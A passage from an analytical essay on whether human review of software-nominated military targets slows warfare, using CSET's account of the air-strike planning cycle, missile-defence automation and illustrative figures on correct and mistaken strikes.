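If the software saves the work of nearly 2,000 people, 125 reviewers are only about 6 per cent of that number, though they would still be a large addition for a headquarters that had planned to run a targeting cell with 20 people. The harder problem is finding people with the right skills. Reviewers need to understand imagery, intelligence reports and the law, and an army can't train hundreds of them in the first week of a war. They also need rest days and replacements, which these sums leave out.

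Hiring more reviewers shortens the queue, but each case still takes ten minutes. That delay is acceptable for a bridge, a depot or a bunker, which will still be there tomorrow. It is also acceptable for the flatbed on the farm road, since even an hour's review would leave the staff most of the morning before the noon deadline.

A strike on a rocket launcher that leaves after five minutes needs a shorter review. If radar has traced the rockets back to their launch point, the staff already know that the target is a launcher and that it is attacking. They still have to check whether civilians are nearby, which one person watching the drone video may be able to do in a minute. If the view is blocked, the commander has to weigh the risk to the troops against the risk to any civilians hidden from view, even if more people review the strike.

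### Seconds to respond

Even a one-minute review is too slow for a ship that has only 30 seconds to respond. Armed forces accepted this long before current AI. CSET dates the automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis to the 1980s. When a crew switches on one of these modes, it decides in advance to shoot down certain objects in a certain place and period.

Automatic fire suits missile defence better than planned strikes. An incoming missile has nobody inside it, its flight path is evidence of an attack, and the enemy sets the pace. None of this is true of a truck parked under trees, so the need for automatic fire against missiles is a poor reason to let software approve strikes on trucks. The same distinction applies to drones. A base under attack from a swarm has seconds to respond, but an army that sends out its own swarm to look for vehicles chooses when to launch it.

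Setting limits in advance, which meaningful human command also requires, still takes careful thought. Suppose a captain allows automatic fire at anything approaching faster than 400 metres a second. That protects airliners, which fly more slowly, but it also lets through cruise missiles that fly at about an airliner's speed. The captain could add objects flying less than 50 metres above the sea, where airliners don't go. This would catch many slower missiles, but might also include a rescue helicopter. A wrong classification can also defeat a limit that looked sensible in advance, as the Patriot crews' experience shows.

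### Where the time goes

Faster nomination doesn't help if another step takes longer. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* sets out the 72-hour cycle that US forces use to plan air strikes, which we can use to test this. The hours in the table count down to the start of the day the aircraft fly.

| Stage | Hours before execution | How software might help, according to CSET |
|---|---|---|
| Setting objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Not examined |
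| Developing and nominating targets | 60 to 36 | Keep target data current in one shared system |
| Choosing weapons and allocating aircraft | 48 to 18 | Gather information on weapons and crews, and draft a schedule in minutes |
| Writing and sending orders | 18 to 12 | Generate the documents for people to approve |

If nominating targets took no time but nothing else changed, the cycle would still last 48 to 60 hours, a saving of 12 to 24 hours depending on how much of the weapons planning could also start earlier. A cycle normally handles hundreds of targets. If each took an hour to review, 38 people working one eight-hour shift each could review 300 within the 24 hours already set aside for target development. Careful review therefore need not delay planned air strikes.

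Dynamic targeting is quicker, but commanders keep only a few aircraft in reserve for it. When those aircraft are busy, nominating more targets just makes the queue longer. CSET warns that artillery will run out of ammunition sooner if it receives targets faster, unless resupply speeds up too.

This reply may not last, because in the same paper CSET also proposes software to speed up the other steps. It estimates that allocating aircraft, which now seems to take 12 to 18 hours, might take only a few, and that producing orders could become almost a push-button task. If that happened, human review would take up a larger share of the time, and commanders would have more reason to cut it. CSET lists pressure to use fewer people and less time among the risks. But the proposed systems don't exist yet, and CSET expects the biggest obstacle to be getting data out of scattered spreadsheets.

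Some of that speed would protect civilians. CSET describes how a staff can move a building from the target list to the no-strike list while another headquarters is still working from the old lists. A shared system that updated both lists at once could prevent a strike on the building, and it could save time without giving anyone less time to judge.

### Fast strikes on the wrong targets

An army gains little from striking quickly if it hits the wrong targets. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 800 are right. Reviewers remove 130 of the 200 wrong ones, but also 20 of the right ones. That leaves 850 targets, of which about 92 per cent are right. The table compares an army with 500 missiles and one with 1,000 cheap drones. It assumes that every weapon hits its target, that the army picks at random when it has more targets than weapons, and that 30 per cent of the approved targets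 have moved by the time the review ends.

| Weapons | Review | Right targets hit | Wrong targets hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 missiles | No | 400 | 100 |
| 500 missiles | Yes | 459 | 41 |
| 1,000 drones | No | 800 | 200 |
| 1,000 drones | Yes | 546 | 49 |

The army with missiles does better by waiting. Even after some targets have moved, it still has more targets than missiles, so the review only improves its choice. The army with drones gives up 254 successful strikes to avoid 151 wrong ones. Whether that is too much depends on what the targets are. A wrong strike mostly wastes a drone if it hits an empty truck, but it kills a family if it hits a home. However, some of the 254 targets that survive may be launchers that are later used to kill the army's own soldiers.

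These invented figures leave out some effects of speed. Quick strikes can make later strikes easier by stopping an enemy from organising a defence. Quick strikes can also escalate a crisis before either government understands it. An army that strikes 1,000 wrongly chosen targets in a day also has less time to notice a repeated mistake than one that strikes 100.

### If the other side doesn't wait

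The argument from adversaries depends on what they do, which public statements don't reliably show. CSET notes that researchers and journalists have described Chinese experiments with decision support at the strategic and tactical levels. The experiments show interest in the technology, but neither they nor China's diplomatic support for a ban on some autonomous weapons establishes how long a Chinese officer would spend checking a nomination in a war. Hepworth and colleagues call the criteria China attached to that support in 2018 technologically and logically implausible.

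Neither China's position nor Russia's opposition to binding rules in Geneva shows that the country's officers have stopped reviewing targets. The United States also opposed binding rules, while saying that people make its lethal decisions.

If an enemy stops having people review its strikes, how much it gains depends on the kind of fighting. An enemy with plenty of cheap drones, facing vehicles that move every few minutes, could gain a real advantage. One with a limited stock of missiles would waste more of them. It would also be easier to fool with decoys such as inflatable launchers, because nobody would check the target before firing. An army facing such an enemy may need automatic defences against its missiles and drones. But that doesn't mean the army should stop reviewing its own strikes on depots and bridges, because the enemy's choice doesn't make those strikes more urgent.

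If each side cuts its reviews because it expects the other to, both may make more mistakes without either becoming faster than the other. An army can't rule out that its rival will cut first, so it has a reason to prepare and practise faster procedures. But it can keep them in reserve until it sees that it is losing battles because it waits. The legal duty to verify targets still applies even if an enemy ignores it.

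An exercise could measure part of what is lost by waiting. Two staffs with the same software and weapons would each fight a live opposing force, but only one would have to review every target the software nominated. Umpires would count the right and wrong targets each staff struck, the targets that escaped during review, and the friendly units those escaped targets then destroyed. The organisers would need to repeat the exercise with fixed and moving targets, and with scarce and plentiful weapons, because an average across all these conditions would hide the cases in which waiting does the most harm.
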